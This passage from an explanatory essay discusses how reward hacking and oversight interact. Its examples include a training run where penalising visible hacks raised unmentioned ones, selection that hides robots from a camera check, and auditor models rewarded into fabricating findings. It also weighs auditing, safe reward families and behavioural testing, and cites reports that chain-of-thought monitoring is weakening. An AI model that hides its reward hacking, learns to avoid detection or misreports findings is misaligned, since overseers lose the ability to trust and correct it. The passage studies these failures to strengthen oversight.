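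Someone who monitored this run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Most of the change was therefore in how much the model wrote about hacking and in new, unmentioned hacks. The comparison points to the penalty as the reason more hacks went unmentioned, but it is a single comparison from one small run.

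Google's run adjusted a single model by reinforcement learning. Population-based training could produce the same effect without any agent learning to hide. Suppose 20 robots in a population of 100 dump parcels. A camera catches 16 of them, and the other 4 happen to dump in a corner outside its view. If selection replaces those 16 with copies of robots that don't dump, the other 4 remain undetected. The camera's detection rate falls from 80% to 0%, although the camera hasn't changed. If dumping also raises fitness, selection will copy the 4 and their number will grow.

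The filter helped, cutting the number of offenders from 20 to 4, and designers may reasonably use a check this way. But they can't then present a clean result from the same check as evidence that the robots are sound. For that, they need a second check that wasn't used in selection.

Designers also leak the signal if they read the audit report, adjust the fitness measure and run evolution again. They have then selected on the audit, though more slowly, so the last claim in the list requires a log of who saw which results.

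Auditors are susceptible to the same effect. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models. When they rewarded it for how alarming its findings were, or for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, or false alarms became common. A company that pays human auditors for each fault they find should expect something similar.

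### Three remedies and what they cost

Researchers who accept that evolved rewards are hard to trust still disagree about what to do. One option is to let evolution search freely and audit the result. This keeps any useful and unexpected rewards the search finds, such as the bird's novelty term. But auditing takes a lot of work, because supporting the claims about the record and the weights requires repeated runs, resets and saved networks. In the auditing games, even well-equipped auditors often missed planted objectives. Defenders of auditing can reply that evolved agents usually run in simulators, where rerunning a lineage takes only computing time, and that nobody has trained the agents to conceal anything.

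The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that before searching for a reward function, researchers should find a family of them in which at least some members are safe, and understand why those are safe. Even a sophisticated search is no help if every function it can choose leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously. Byrnes accepts that the exact settings within such a family may need trial and error, but warns that even these would be hard to test because the test environment will differ from the real world.

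However, no such family is known for very capable agents. For small agents, potential shaping offers a modest version, in which people would write the true reward and evolution could choose any potential to add to it. The best policy would stay the same, which would rule out rewards like the bird's novelty term. Critics can also point to CoinRun, where the reward was simple and correct but the agent learned to run right. Understanding a reward well supports the claim about ranking outcomes, but not the claim about what the agent pursues. Byrnes treats designing a reward and designing a motivation as separate problems, so CoinRun is less an objection to this approach than evidence that much work would remain.

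The third option is to ignore the reward, test the agent's behaviour and monitor it in use. This takes the least work, examines the agent directly, and is how people come to trust most machines. But tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. Monitoring is supposed to catch the rest, and it may be getting harder for language models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*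 (2026) likewise reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Byrnes raises a deeper problem for any agent trained on what its overseers observe. Penalties for stealing and for getting caught stealing look identical in the training data, so a capable agent might learn only to avoid getting caught. A supporter of testing can answer that a warehouse robot has no written reasoning to disguise and probably no idea that anyone is watching. Its monitors can also count parcels at the far end of the conveyor belt, and that count is hard to fake by driving differently.

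If the robot's policy is frozen and its building is much like the test buildings, that answer seems good enough, and explaining the thirteenth mutation of its pickup weight would add little. The answer gets weaker with each round of further training, because an earlier policy completed the 3,000 clean shifts. The company then has to repeat the tests after every update or find out what the reward is training the robot to do.
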